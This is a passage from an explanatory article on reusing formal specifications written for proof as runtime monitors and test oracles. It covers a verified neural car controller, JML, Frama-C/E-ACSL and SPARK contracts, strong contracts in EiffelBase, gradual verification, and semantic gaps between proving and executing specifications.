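# Reusing formal specifications written for proof as runtime monitors and test oracles for learned systems

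## What is a specification written for proof, and what else can it do?

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language with a mathematically defined meaning. It determines whether any given execution, meaning a sequence of states the system might pass through, is acceptable. Engineers write such specifications mainly to prove that every possible execution of a design is acceptable, but the same specification can also be used to check a single execution. In testing before release, it can serve as a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether the observed behaviour was correct. Once the system is in operation, it can serve as a runtime monitor, a program that reads what the system is doing and reports whether the behaviour satisfies or violates the specification.

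Hierons, Bogdanov and colleagues (2009), in *Using Formal Specifications to Support Testing*, describe how the people who proved things about software and the people who tested it were long separate and began as rivals, but came to see their methods as complementary. Testing often accounts for more than half of a project's development cost, and they suggest that helping to automate it may turn out to be one of the most significant benefits of building a formal model.

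Reusing specifications matters more when a system contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. A neural network that picks a car's speed is one example. Nobody can review a network's weights line by line like code, so engineers have to rely more on checking what the network does.

### A car in front of a wall

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains its method with a deliberately crude example. A car moves along a straight line, and its position p is positive at the start. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds and can change the velocity v instantly, which is impossible in a real car. The safety requirement is that p > 0 always holds. Position 0 can be pictured as a wall, with negative velocities pointing towards it.

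The requirement concerns the car's position, but the controller chooses its velocity v. The controller may not be able to change v for another T seconds, and in that time the car moves by Tv. A velocity is therefore safe to choose now if p + Tv > 0.

If p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, a velocity of −18 m/s carries the car 9 m towards the wall and leaves 1 m, so the choice passes. At −25 m/s the car would travel 12.5 m and end up 2.5 m beyond the wall, so the choice fails. The limit is −20 m/s, which also fails because it puts the car at exactly 0. Every velocity above that limit belongs to the control envelope, the set of control actions proved safe in a given state, and a controller may choose any of them. Prebet and colleagues verify the envelope rather than any one controller, so a single proof covers every controller that stays inside it.

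The same content can be written as a contract, which is a specification split into what a component may assume (the precondition) and what it must then deliver (the postcondition). The controller may assume p > 0 and must deliver a v with p + Tv > 0. There are also two requirements on the controller's surroundings: the car must move at the velocity the controller set, and the next turn must come within T seconds.

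### Proving, testing and monitoring the same condition

A proof covers all executions of a model, a test covers chosen executions of the real system, and a monitor covers the execution in progress. Nearly every difficulty in moving a specification from one use to another comes from these differences, and the car example is simple enough to show them in full.

To prove the car safe, we look for an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state. An invariant is inductive if each step of the system preserves it, and here p > 0 is inductive. Suppose p > 0 when the controller runs, and the controller picks a v with p + Tv > 0. After t seconds, for t up to T, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, that position is at least p, which is positive. If v is negative, the car is closest to the wall at t = T, where its position is p + Tv, which is positive because of the controller's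 choice of v. So p > 0 holds throughout the cycle and at the start of the next one, and therefore after any number of cycles.

If the controller ran out of permitted choices, the model would satisfy the requirement trivially, because a system with no next step can't break any rule. That doesn't happen here, because v = 0 is permitted whenever p > 0.

Prebet and colleagues write the whole claim as a formula of differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computation with continuous motion:

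T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

In this formula, ctrl stands for picking any v that satisfies p + Tv > 0, and plant stands for moving at that velocity for at most T seconds. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The symbols T and p have no fixed values, so the proof isn't limited to 10 m and half a second.

To test a particular controller, a tester picks positions, runs the controller on them and checks whether p + Tv > 0 for each output. Suppose a badly trained network returns −18 m/s whatever the position. It passes at 50 m, 10 m and 9.5 m but fails at 9 m. A tester who checks positions one at a time, all above 9 m, will find no failure, even though the controller can hit the wall from those positions. Starting from 10 m, the car is 1 m from the wall after half a second and goes through it in the next half-second. A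 network verifier, which analyses a network's arithmetic over whole regions of inputs, could search all positive positions at once for violations of the contract "if p > 0, then p + Tv > 0".

In operation, the monitor checks the same inequality, p + Tv > 0, on every command before it takes effect, using p from the sensors and the v proposed by the network. If the inequality is false, a fallback takes over, which is a simple action or controller that has been proved safe (here, v = 0 is enough). Checking the proposed velocity gives an earlier warning than checking only the position. A car 10 m from the wall with a velocity of −25 m/s reaches it in 0.4 s, and a monitor for the bare requirement p > 0 would report nothing until the crash. Prebet and colleagues derive the monitor's formula mechanically from the verified envelope. For this car, the derivation adds only the conditions that the controller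 must leave p unchanged and reset the clock.

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, describe the difference between proving and monitoring using sets. A run is a possibly infinite sequence of a system's states, and an execution is a finite beginning of a run, which is all that anyone can observe. A specification defines a set of acceptable sequences. Model checking, the automatic form of proof that explores every computation of a model, determines whether everything the system can produce is in that set, while a monitor checks only whether one given execution is. Monitoring often takes much less computation, and it works even on a black box that has no model.

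A monitor's answer is called its verdict, and Leucker and Schallhart argue that two possible verdicts are too few. After an hour without a collision, the verdict on "p > 0 always holds" should be "not yet decided" rather than "true", since the property may fail in the next second. They regard testing with an oracle as close to the same activity as monitoring, with differences only in habit. Testers usually write their oracles directly instead of generating them from a specification, and people who build monitors rarely think about which inputs to try.

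A proof does not establish that its model is right. Suppose the car's computer is busy and the controller runs again after 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s. At the permitted −18 m/s, the car then travels 10.8 m, which is 0.8 m too far. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the controller is never late. Hierons and colleagues conclude that testing remains important even where people believe a proof exists, partly because tests can expose a false assumption in the proof. Leucker and Schallhart similarly conclude that when a proof relies on assumptions about the environment, monitors should check those assumptions at runtime.

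### The dispute about executable specifications

All of this assumes that a computer can evaluate the specification, and computer scientists once disagreed about whether that is desirable. Hayes and Jones argued in 1989 against executable specifications, because executability limits what a specification language can express and tempts programmers to copy the specification's algorithm. They also argued that running individual cases is far weaker than proving general properties. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied by making their own examples run in a logic programming language. Their specification of sorting requires only that the output be an ordered permutation of the input, and Fuchs's version generates permutations until it finds an ordered one. This works but is impractical for long lists (ten different elements already have 3,628,800 permutations),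 and Fuchs grants that such searches can be inefficient. Much of this disagreement doesn't apply to oracles and monitors, because they only check outputs, and checking that a list is in order and has the same elements as the input is quick. However, a program can't even check some specifications as written. For example, Hayes and Jones accept a computed square root if some exact real root lies within 0.01 of it, and Fuchs says nobody could use that wording to test a candidate answer. For an answer r above 0.01, a program can instead check that the original number lies between (r − 0.01)² and (r + 0.01)², but somebody has to work out that replacement, and not every construct that is convenient in a proof has one.

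### The oracle problem

In the car example, the hard part was getting a condition to evaluate, and the testers had one before they began. Most testers don't. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. By the time of that survey, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, but someone or something still has to judge each output, and where no specification exists, a person usually does it. The survey collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 concerned oracles based on specifications and 56 concerned what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

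A test oracle can detect some wrong results without having the correct answer. The software-testing site DevelopSense, drawing on the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the result must be wrong. The same check would not catch 0.5, which is also wrong.

Barr and colleagues measure oracles against an imaginary ground truth that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general no oracle can be both. The car's condition is sound as long as the model's assumptions hold, but it isn't complete. Suppose the monitor rejects −25 m/s at 10 m, but the controller's next turn would have come after only 0.3 s. The car would then have been 2.5 m from the wall, and the controller could have stopped it.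 That rejection is a false alarm, a reported violation where the behaviour was acceptable. The condition raises some false alarms because it allows for the latest possible turn.

Learned components make the oracle problem worse because people usually build them for tasks whose rules nobody could write. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures, which is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. A formal specification would have to define which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. The network follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, but there is no specification to check it against.

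Writing a specification can be difficult even when the task is simple to define. Bollig compares two small networks of the same shape. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which are more like those produced by training. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. The second network fails the specification "the output equals the larger input" on all three pairs. With a permitted error of 0.1, it passes on the first two pairs and fails on the last, where the error is 0.21. The right tolerance depends on what the output is for, which can't be determined from the weights.

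Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, name the lack of a clear behavioural specification as one of the main challenges in monitoring learned components. They compare data instead of judging behaviour. They record the ranges of values that a classifier's neurons produced when it decided correctly, and separately the ranges when it decided wrongly. The monitor accepts a new input if its values fall only within the ranges from correct decisions, returns "uncertain" if they fall within both sets, and rejects everything else. This can give a useful warning, but the verdict is based on resemblance to past cases, and a network may well classify an unfamiliar picture correctly. Five years later, Bollig's lecture notes still start from the lack of a specification, and turn to narrower properties that people can write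 down, such as robustness, which means that a small change to an image should not entirely change its classification.

The car avoids the gap in a different way, because nobody has to define good driving to write p + Tv > 0. The condition describes how a chosen velocity moves the car, and it comes from the laws of motion, whatever the network has learned. It is only a partial specification, because a controller that always returned v = 0 would satisfy it without ever moving the car.

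## How is a program contract turned into a runtime check and a test oracle?

The contract for the car's controller reduces to one inequality, which a program can evaluate directly. Contracts for ordinary software are often harder to evaluate because they may compare the state after a call with the state before it, describe every element of a collection, or use mathematical objects that are not in the code. Compilers for several specification languages can still turn many such contracts into executable checks.

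### Compiling the contract of a sorting routine

*Static versus Dynamic Verification in Why3, Frama-C and SPARK 2014* (Kosmatov, Marché and colleagues, 2016) gives a contract for a routine that sorts an array of integers. The precondition is that the array exists. The postcondition is that a[i] ≤ a[j] for all positions i ≤ j, and that the final contents are a permutation of the original ones. Automatic provers can prove that a selection sort, which repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining element into place, satisfies this contract.

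To check the contract at run time, a compiler renames the original routine and puts a wrapper in its place, so that every caller now reaches the wrapper. For an array of n elements, the wrapper does roughly this:

```
sort(a):
    if a is null: report a precondition violation
    before = copy of a
    original_sort(a)
    for i from 0 to n-1:
        for j from i to n-1:
            if a[i] > a[j]: report a postcondition violation
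    for each v in before:
        if count(v, a) ≠ count(v, before): report a postcondition violation
```

The wrapper copies the array before the routine runs because the postcondition refers to the original contents, which most contract languages write with the keyword "old", and those contents no longer exist afterward. It must copy the elements themselves. A Java array variable holds only a reference to the array, so if the wrapper saved just the reference, "before" and "a" would refer to the same array and the permutation check would always pass.

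The phrase "for all positions i ≤ j" becomes two nested loops, which is possible because the positions have a finite range. This literal translation makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for n elements, or 500,500 for 1,000 elements. Comparing each element with the next would be enough and takes 999 comparisons, but someone has to notice that the two checks are equivalent.

The permutation clause needs more than a loop. Kosmatov and colleagues define a permutation by four rules: an array is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, the relation works in both directions, and permutations can be chained. These rules suit a proof about selection sort, which only swaps elements, but they give a program no direct way to decide whether two arrays are permutations of each other. A program can instead check that every integer occurs equally often in both arrays. Because the arrays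 have the same length, it only has to compare counts for the values in the original, rather than for infinitely many integers.

If the routine turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], both checks pass. A faulty routine that returns [1, 1, 2] passes the first check, since the result is in order, but fails the second because the 3 is missing.

*The JML and JUnit Way of Unit Testing and its Implementation* (Cheon and Leavens, 2004) describes the wrappers that a compiler generates for the Java Modeling Language (JML), a contract language for Java. These wrappers also check the class invariant, a condition on every valid object of a class, before and after the call. If the routine ends with an exception, the wrapper checks a separate postcondition for exceptions and then rethrows the exception. As long as no check fails, the program behaves as it would without the wrappers, except that it runs more slowly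 and uses more memory.

The wrapper doesn't depend on how the original routine computes its result, so the same construction can wrap a neural network, such as one that picks the car's velocity.

### Model fields and ghost code

Some contracts describe data in a form that the program doesn't store. Leavens, Cheon and colleagues (2006), in *How the Design of JML Accommodates Both Runtime Assertion Checking and Formal Verification*, specify a stack using a model field, a variable that exists only in the specification and in this case holds a mathematical sequence. After push(x), the sequence must equal the old sequence with x added at the front. The contract belongs to an interface, so it can't refer to the variables of any particular implementation.

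To make the model field computable, the programmer writes a function from the program's real variables to the abstract value (JML's keyword for this is "represents"). If a stack keeps its items in an array with the newest last, the function reads the array backwards. The wrapper calls this function before and after push, then compares the two sequences. A stack built from linked nodes needs a different function but can keep the same contract.

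Other facts can't be computed from the current state. Selection sort needs at most n − 1 swaps, and a contract could set that limit, but the number of swaps can't be determined from the sorted array. Ghost code can count them with a ghost variable that starts at 0 and a ghost statement that adds 1 at every swap. A build keeps the counter as a real variable when checks are on and can omit it otherwise, because ghost code cannot affect the program's results.

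### JML, E-ACSL and SPARK

Some languages that support both proof and run-time checking were first designed for proof and others for checking. According to Kosmatov and colleagues, JML began with run-time checking. Its contracts can call Java methods that have no side effects. This makes the contracts easy to execute, but proof tools must then translate those methods into logic, which is difficult. JML also has constructs that no program can execute. The *JML Tutorial* for OpenJML, a current JML tool, warns that the compiler ignores some of them when it generates checks. A run that reports no violations may therefore not have checked the whole contract.

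By contrast, ACSL, the contract language of the C analysis platform Frama-C, was mainly for proof. A later tool called E-ACSL translates a subset of it into C code that runs alongside the program. The subset leaves out quantifiers whose range isn't visibly finite and symbols defined only by axioms. In 2016, E-ACSL also didn't support clauses that list what a function may modify. The sortedness clause fits the subset because i and j stay within the array's bounds.

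An ACSL contract can require a pointer to refer to valid memory, but C has no operation that tests this, so the code E-ACSL generates calls a library that tracks every relevant allocation, release and initialisation. For contracts that use unbounded integers, the tool uses a library for large numbers, though an analysis shows that machine integers suffice in most places.

SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for safety-critical software, originally had its own specification language for proof only. Ada gained executable contracts in 2012, and the designers of SPARK 2014 adopted these and built a new prover for them. They wanted a contract to have the same meaning in a proof as in a running program, so they forbade side effects in any function that a contract uses and required the prover to show that evaluating the contract can't cause an error.

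### From a check to a test oracle

A wrapper reports violations but doesn't choose the test inputs. Cheon and Leavens built jmlunit, an early tool for choosing them, on top of the Java testing framework JUnit. The programmer supplies some values of each type, and jmlunit calls each method with every combination of them. The programmer doesn't have to work out the expected outputs beforehand.

If the precondition fails on entry, jmlunit discards the input as "meaningless", because the contract specifies no behavior for it. If the postcondition or the invariant fails, the test fails. The test also fails if a precondition fails deeper inside the call. Suppose the sorting routine calls swap(i, j), whose contract requires both positions to lie inside the array, and passes a position beyond the end. The tester's input was valid, so the mistake is in the sorting routine.

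Discarding an input that fails the precondition makes sense only when a test generator made the call. In operation, a failed precondition means that another part of the system called the routine wrongly, and a monitor should report it.

Cheon and Leavens demonstrate jmlunit on a method that adds kilograms to a person's weight. The contract requires the method to throw an exception if the amount is negative, but the code adds it anyway. jmlunit called the method with every combination of three persons and seven integers, and six of the 21 calls failed, all with −1 or −22. Cheon and Leavens had missed this error in the first version of their paper. In their wider use of the tool, almost half of the failed tests came from mistakes in the specification rather than the code.

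The tool also reports how many calls were meaningful, which was 31 of 33 in this demonstration. Without that number, a tester could see a success in a session where the tool discarded every call. This can easily happen with binary search, which requires a sorted array. Random arrays are almost never sorted unless they are very short, so a useful generator has to construct sorted ones.

### Do stronger contracts find more faults?

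The routine that turned [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2] would pass any number of tests if its contract required only a sorted result. In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) measured how much this matters in 21 classes from EiffelBase, a data structure library that Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years.

One of its routines, merge_right, inserts one list into another at a cursor. The library's own contract required the new length to equal the sum of the two old lengths and the cursor to stay where it was. When the cursor stood before the first element, the routine inserted the new elements one place too late. Merging "un" into "fold", for example, gave "funold" instead of "unfold". This result satisfied the contract because its length and cursor position were both correct. The stronger contract uses a model sequence to require that the new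 sequence consist of the old one up to the cursor, then the inserted list, then the rest of the old one.

Polikarpova and colleagues wrote such postconditions and invariants for all 21 classes without changing the code. They also kept nearly all the preconditions, since these determine which inputs count as valid. A random testing tool then ran thirty 80-minute sessions per class with each set of contracts, using the same random seeds for both. The sessions totaled 1,680 hours and about 87 million test cases.

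| | Standard contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found | 48 | 103 |
| Found only with these contracts | 7 | 62 |
| Failures whose real cause lay in an earlier, undetected error | 12 | 1 |
| Ratio of specification to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Longer testing with the standard contracts would not have found the 62 additional faults, because those contracts accept the faulty behaviour. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults as bugs to be fixed. Seven faults appeared only with the standard contracts, four of them because the researchers had tightened a few preconditions on tree classes in the other set of contracts, which excluded the inputs that triggered those faults.

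Strong contracts also located the source of an error more accurately. In one class for sets, the routine "replace" could introduce a duplicate element. The standard contracts revealed the error only when "remove" deleted one copy and left the other. The stronger invariant failed as soon as "replace" finished.

The contracts took about one person-month to write and another person-week to correct through trial tests. Polikarpova and colleagues report 0.46 elements of specification for each element of code, compared with typically between 1.5 and 9 for correctness proofs. A team that has written a full contract for a proof has already done this work, which is a good argument for using the contract in testing too. The contract may need changes, though. In *A Case Study in JML-based Software Validation*, du Bousquet, Ledru and colleagues ran into difficulties when they tested a small Java application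 with JML annotations written for a proof.

Because the code and the random seeds were the same, the experiment is strong evidence that the contracts caused the difference in results. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond data structures, because sequences and sets describe them unusually well. A smaller trial in C# found nine faults, using contracts that a bachelor's student wrote for nine classes in about 50 hours. Those classes had no earlier contracts for comparison, and the researchers could not get the original developers to assess the faults.

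### What the checks cost

Strong contracts did not slow the Eiffel tests down overall. In equal time, the tool ran 44.4 million test cases with strong contracts and 42.5 million with standard contracts, even though computing a model sequence often means walking through the whole data structure. Polikarpova and colleagues suggest that random tests mostly create small structures, on which the walk is short. A monitor in operation may have to check much larger structures.

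Checking a precondition on every recursive call can make a program much slower. Ferreiro, Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstract Call Patterns for Optimizing Run-Time Checks*, give the example of a program that searches a list for a number. It examines the first element and, if that doesn't match, calls itself on the rest. The precondition requires the argument to be a list of numbers, so each check has to visit every element. For a list of 1,000 elements, the search itself takes at most about 1,000 steps. If it reaches the end of the list, the checks visit 1,000 elements on the first call, 999 on the second and so on, about 500,000 in total. With the checks, the worst-case running time grows with the square of the list's length instead of in proportion to the length.

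Caching earlier results can avoid the repetition, but it uses more memory. According to Ferreiro and colleagues, programmers tend to tolerate occasional simple checks and switch off resource-intensive ones. This is a problem for reusing a proof's specification, because its most informative clauses are often resource-intensive to check.

### Proving some of the contract and checking the rest

Most of those 500,000 visits are unnecessary. Once the whole list has passed the check, every remaining part of it must also be a list of numbers, so the program needs to check only the outermost call. Ferreiro and colleagues automate reasoning of this kind for Prolog programs. Their analyser calculates which properties must hold at each point, taking account of checks that have already passed. It treats different calling situations separately, so it can remove a check from recursive calls and keep it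 for calls from unknown code. It also handles each property in a contract separately, so it can remove one check even when it can't prove the rest.

An unfinished proof can be useful in the same way. *Combined Static and Dynamic Verification of Object Oriented Software Through Partial Proofs* (Chimento, 2019) points out that most verification methods discard such proofs, and presents StaRVOOrS, a Java tool that keeps them. A proof attempt usually splits into cases. Suppose a prover shows that a sorting routine is correct for arrays of length 0 and 1 but cannot finish the proof for longer ones. The program then needs to check the postcondition only when the array has at least two elements. StaRVOOrS combines these contracts with rules about the order of events, such as a login before a purchase, and a monitor checks whatever the prover could not establish.

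Gradual verification applies the same division to incomplete specifications. A programmer can write "? and x.f = 2", where the question mark stands for conditions not yet written down. If the verifier needs a further fact to complete a proof, and that fact doesn't contradict what is already there, it assumes the fact and inserts a run-time check for it. An early design checked every obligation at run time, including those already proved. Its successor, Gradual C0, checks only the unproved ones, and its developers measured a significant gain in speed.

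Dropping checks is safe only if the reasoning behind it is correct. In *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution*, Zimmerman, DiVincenzo and Aldrich (2023) proved for a formal model of Gradual C0 that a program meets its specification whenever all the remaining checks pass. While working on the proof, they discovered that the tool itself sometimes dropped a check it needed, because its static part kept a recursive definition closed until it was explicitly opened, while its run-time part expanded the definition completely. Thorough testing had missed this error. Gradual C0 also doesn't support arrays or quantified formulas, so it still can't handle the sorting contract.

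### Turning a test model into a monitor

Many teams have elaborate tests but no contract written for proof. In *Combining Testing and Runtime Verification Techniques*, Falzon and Pace derive monitors from such tests. They use QuickCheck, which generates random tests, and Larva, a runtime monitoring tool.

For software whose behaviour depends on the order of calls, a QuickCheck tester draws a diagram of states and arrows. Each arrow specifies a function to call, a precondition for choosing it, a postcondition to check after the call, and an update to the test's own records. In one example, a program sends messages over a channel and receives acknowledgements, and the test counts the acknowledgements outstanding. The precondition for calling "receive" is that this count is above zero, and the postcondition is that the call did not time out. QuickCheck generates a test by following arrows at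 random, so the same diagram provides both the test inputs and the checks on the results.

A monitor doesn't control which calls happen, so it needs only the part of the diagram that checks them. Falzon and Pace split each arrow in two. When the program enters the function, the monitor evaluates the precondition. When the program leaves it, the monitor evaluates the postcondition and moves either to the next state or to a "bad" state that signals a violation. If the program does something the diagram doesn't cover, the monitor goes to an idle state, which doesn't count as a violation. Each call gets a unique number so that the monitor can match each exit with its entry, even when a function calls itself or runs several times at once. Falzon and Pace prove that the monitor catches exactly the same faulty sequences of calls as the original test.

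They then applied the translation to Riak, a distributed database that keeps copies of each object on several machines. Their diagrams covered the records Riak uses to work out which copy is newest, how it stores and retrieves objects, and how it confirms that enough machines have saved an object. They also converted one of Riak's own tests. The translation worked, but some of the monitors depended on conditions that were true only in the tests.

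The diagram for storing and retrieving, for example, keeps its own list of stored objects and requires every retrieved object to match an entry in that list. This works in a test, where all the calls come from QuickCheck. In a live database, another process may store an object without the monitor observing it. When that object is retrieved, the postcondition fails because the object isn't in the monitor's list, even though Riak worked correctly. This false alarm is consistent with the equivalence proof, because the original test would also have failed on the same sequence of observed calls. To avoid it, the monitor has to observe every process that stores objects, or get its information from the live system instead of its own list.

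## What does a proof need from a specification that a test does not, and the reverse?

A prover reasons about the formulas in a specification, while a test or monitor has to compute their values. Leavens and colleagues encountered this difference when they designed JML for both uses, and they list four problems: notation, undefined expressions, side effects and mathematical concepts. Notation and mathematical concepts were fairly simple to fix. Programmers had objected to the mathematical notation of earlier languages, so JML builds on Java's expressions and adds only five symbols, with words such as "forall" for the rest. Sets and sequences are ordinary Java classes whose methods return a new object instead of changing the old one, so runtime checks can use them safely. Undefined expressions and side effects were harder. Proof and testing also differ in how they handle quantifiers and numbers,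 and in how much detail they require.

### Quantifiers with no finite range

A loop can check every position in an array, but it can't confirm a statement about all integers. It may find a counterexample, but if the statement is true, the loop never finishes. A prover can handle an infinite range because it doesn't try the integers one by one.

JML and SPARK accept only quantifiers with finite ranges, and Kosmatov and colleagues point out that this rules out some specifications. For example, a problem about a game of patience from a 2014 verification competition needs a statement about infinitely many sequences, which neither language can express.

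Statements that something exists are difficult for provers too. Kosmatov and colleagues give the example of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 12 the answer is 6, and a theorem guarantees that there are integers a and b with 30a + 12b = 6. Suppose the contract requires such integers to exist for whatever the routine returns. If the routine wrongly returned 4, a program searching for a and b would never stop, because there are none. It is also usually hard for automatic provers to prove that a and b exist in general.

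Ghost code helps with both by calculating a and b along the way. Euclid's algorithm divides 30 by 12 and gets the remainder 6, so the ghost code records that 6 = 1 × 30 − 2 × 12. The next division, 12 by 6, leaves no remainder, and the algorithm stops with a = 1 and b = −2. Checking the postcondition then takes one line of arithmetic. This requires a step-by-step algorithm to annotate. A neural network trained to output the divisor has no such steps, so it would have to output a and b as well.

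### Expressions with no value

Leavens and colleagues use the assertion "denom > 0 && num/denom > 1", where && is Java's "and". If denom is 0, Java finds the left side false and stops, so the assertion is false. With the two sides swapped, Java divides by zero first and throws an exception, even though in logic "A and B" always means the same as "B and A".

Many verification languages keep the laws of logic by giving every expression a value. In such a language, num/0 is an unspecified integer. This suits automatic provers, which make the same assumption, but it has odd consequences. In Why3, a verification platform with its own specification language, 1/0 = 1/0 is true. In ACSL, an assertion that the contents of a pointer equal themselves is true even if the pointer is invalid, whereas E-ACSL reports an error when it runs the same assertion.

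An automatic checker can miss a crash if it gives an undefined expression a value. Chalin's *Early Detection of JML Specification Errors using ESC/Java2* describes a method, minLen, that returns the length of the shorter of two arrays. Its contract requires the result to equal the smaller of a.length and b.length, but doesn't forbid the arrays to be null (Java's word for "no object"). A program calls minLen with null for both arrays and passes the result n to a second method, which requires n ≤ a.length. ESC/Java2, an automatic checker for Java programs with JML contracts, reported no errors, but the program crashed with a null pointer exception. The checker had treated "null.length" as an unknown integer. Both n and a.length were equal to that integer, so the second method's precondition was true.

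Chalin (2007), in *Are the Logical Foundations of Verifying Compiler Prototypes Matching user Expectations?*, asked industrial developers what an assertion should mean in such cases, and whether proof tools and run-time checkers should agree. Based on their answers, Chalin proposed that an assertion should be valid only if it is both defined and true. An assertion that divides by zero would then fail, as it does when the program runs. The respondents were volunteers. Chalin (2005), in *use of assertions in practice*, invited newsgroup readers who used assertions to fill in a questionnaire, then repeated the invitation on the technology site Slashdot. The respondents may therefore have cared more about assertions than most developers do. But they are also the people most likely to write contracts, so their expectations are relevant.

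To apply the new meaning, ESC/Java2 generates a second condition from each assertion, stating when the assertion has a value, and must prove both. For a division, the condition requires a nonzero divisor. For A && B, it requires A to have a value, and B to have a value whenever A is true. "denom > 0 && num/denom > 1" always meets this condition, but with the two operands swapped, it fails when denom is 0. With this check on, the tool reported the possible null in minLen's contract and found about 50 errors in the JML specifications of Java's standard library.

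Chalin and Rioux (2008), in *JML Runtime Assertion Checking*, report that JML changed its semantics so that an assertion holds only if it is "defined and true", and describe how they redesigned its run-time checker to match. The change makes it easier to assign blame, because a false precondition is the caller's mistake and an undefined one is a mistake in the contract.

### Checks that change the program

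Suppose a contract requires the next item in a stream to be positive, and the check calls next() to look at it. The call also removes the item, so the program behaves differently when checks are on, which can hide a real bug or create a new one. A formula in a prover has no such effect because the prover doesn't execute it.

JML therefore allows a contract to call only methods declared "pure", which may not change any existing data. Leavens and colleagues found that this excludes some methods that seem harmless. Java's strings, for example, calculate a hash code (a number used for fast lookup) on first use and store it, which counts as a side effect. In one compiler they worked on, testing whether two objects were equal could trigger a postponed calculation.

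This causes a wider problem because any method that overrides a pure method must also be pure. The equality test that all Java objects share therefore can't be pure, yet the contract of almost any collection needs to compare elements. Leavens and colleagues propose a second equality test that exists only in the specification and gives the same answer without the side effects. As of March 2004, the JML tools couldn't handle all the details, so this remedy was not in the released version.

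When a program's threads run at the same time and share data, a check on that data is reliable only if its thread first locks the data against changes by the others. But taking a lock can delay the other threads, which is a side effect. One proposal by Leavens and colleagues is to allow such a check only when its thread already holds the lock.

Ghost code carries the same risk, since it must not affect the program's results. Why3 and SPARK check this automatically. According to Kosmatov and colleagues, Frama-C did not check it in 2016, because two C pointers can refer to the same memory, which makes it hard to rule out that a ghost statement changes real data through one of them.

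### Numbers in proofs and in machines

In *Your Proof Fails?*, Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015) verify a C function that adds 1 to an array element. An assertion just before the addition requires that a[i] + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647, the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The prover treats a[i] + 1 as an unbounded mathematical integer, so the assertion rules out an overflow.

A literal translation into C would miss the one value it should catch. If a[i] is already 2,147,483,647, adding 1 typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which is below the limit, so the check passes. E-ACSL avoids this with its library for large numbers. SPARK has a compiler switch for evaluating contracts with unlimited precision, so that they mean the same in a proof and at run time. JML contracts originally used Java's fixed-size integers, and Leavens and colleagues report that this made some published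 JML specifications contradictory.

Real numbers are harder still. Provers handle them fairly well, but Kosmatov and colleagues see no obvious way to make them executable and mention only approximations. For example, when p = 0.07 m, T = 0.1 s and v = −0.7 m/s, the car's condition p + Tv > 0 is false because the sum is exactly 0. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, however, 0.1 × 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.07, so the computed sum is about 10⁻¹⁷ and the monitor accepts a command that the proved condition rejects.

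An error this small makes no practical difference to a real car. But to claim that the proof covers the monitor, an engineer has to require a small margin above zero, at least as large as the possible rounding error. The monitor will then reject a few acceptable commands.

### The choices made in Why3, Frama-C and SPARK

Frama-C and SPARK both translate programs into Why3's language and use the same provers through it, but their specification languages differ. Kosmatov and colleagues compare them as they stood in 2016:

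| | Why3 | ACSL (Frama-C) | E-ACSL (Frama-C) | SPARK 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts can run | no | no | yes | yes |
| Division by zero in a contract | has an unknown value | has an unknown value | error at run time | error at run time; prover must rule it out |
| Quantifiers over infinite ranges | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unbounded integers | yes | yes | yes | partly, with a compiler switch |
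| Tool checks that ghost code is harmless | yes | no | no | yes |

Why3 ignores specifications when it runs programs, so its designers did not have to reconcile the needs of proof and execution. In Frama-C, ACSL remains a rich language for proof, but a line that is valid in ACSL can produce an error in E-ACSL. SPARK comes closest to giving specifications the same meaning in proof and execution. Its designers gave up infinite ranges. They also banned pointers, which makes side effects much easier to detect.

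Giving a contract the same meaning in proof and in testing is useful when a team can prove only part of a system. Suppose a SPARK routine calls a routine written in C. The proof of the SPARK routine assumes that the C routine satisfies its contract, and testers can run the same contract to check the C routine. A learned component could take the C routine's place if somebody can write a contract for it.

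### Conditions that only the proof needs

*Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (Becker, Lourenço and Marché, 2021) uses a routine that calculates whole-number square roots. For an input n, it must return an r with r² ≤ n < (r + 1)², so for n = 10 it must return 3. The routine starts with r = n and counts down until r² ≤ n. To save work, it keeps r² in a variable y and updates it using another variable, z.

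A tester needs only the requirement on the result. The proof also needs four loop invariants, conditions that hold before the loop and after every pass through it:

- 0 ≤ r ≤ n
- y = r²
- n < (r + 1)²
- z = 1 − 2r

The proof needs the loop invariants because the prover doesn't run the loop. After the loop, the prover can use only the invariants and the exit condition, y ≤ n. The invariant y = r² then gives r² ≤ n, and the invariant n < (r + 1)² supplies the other half of the requirement. The invariant about z shows that each update of y is correct.

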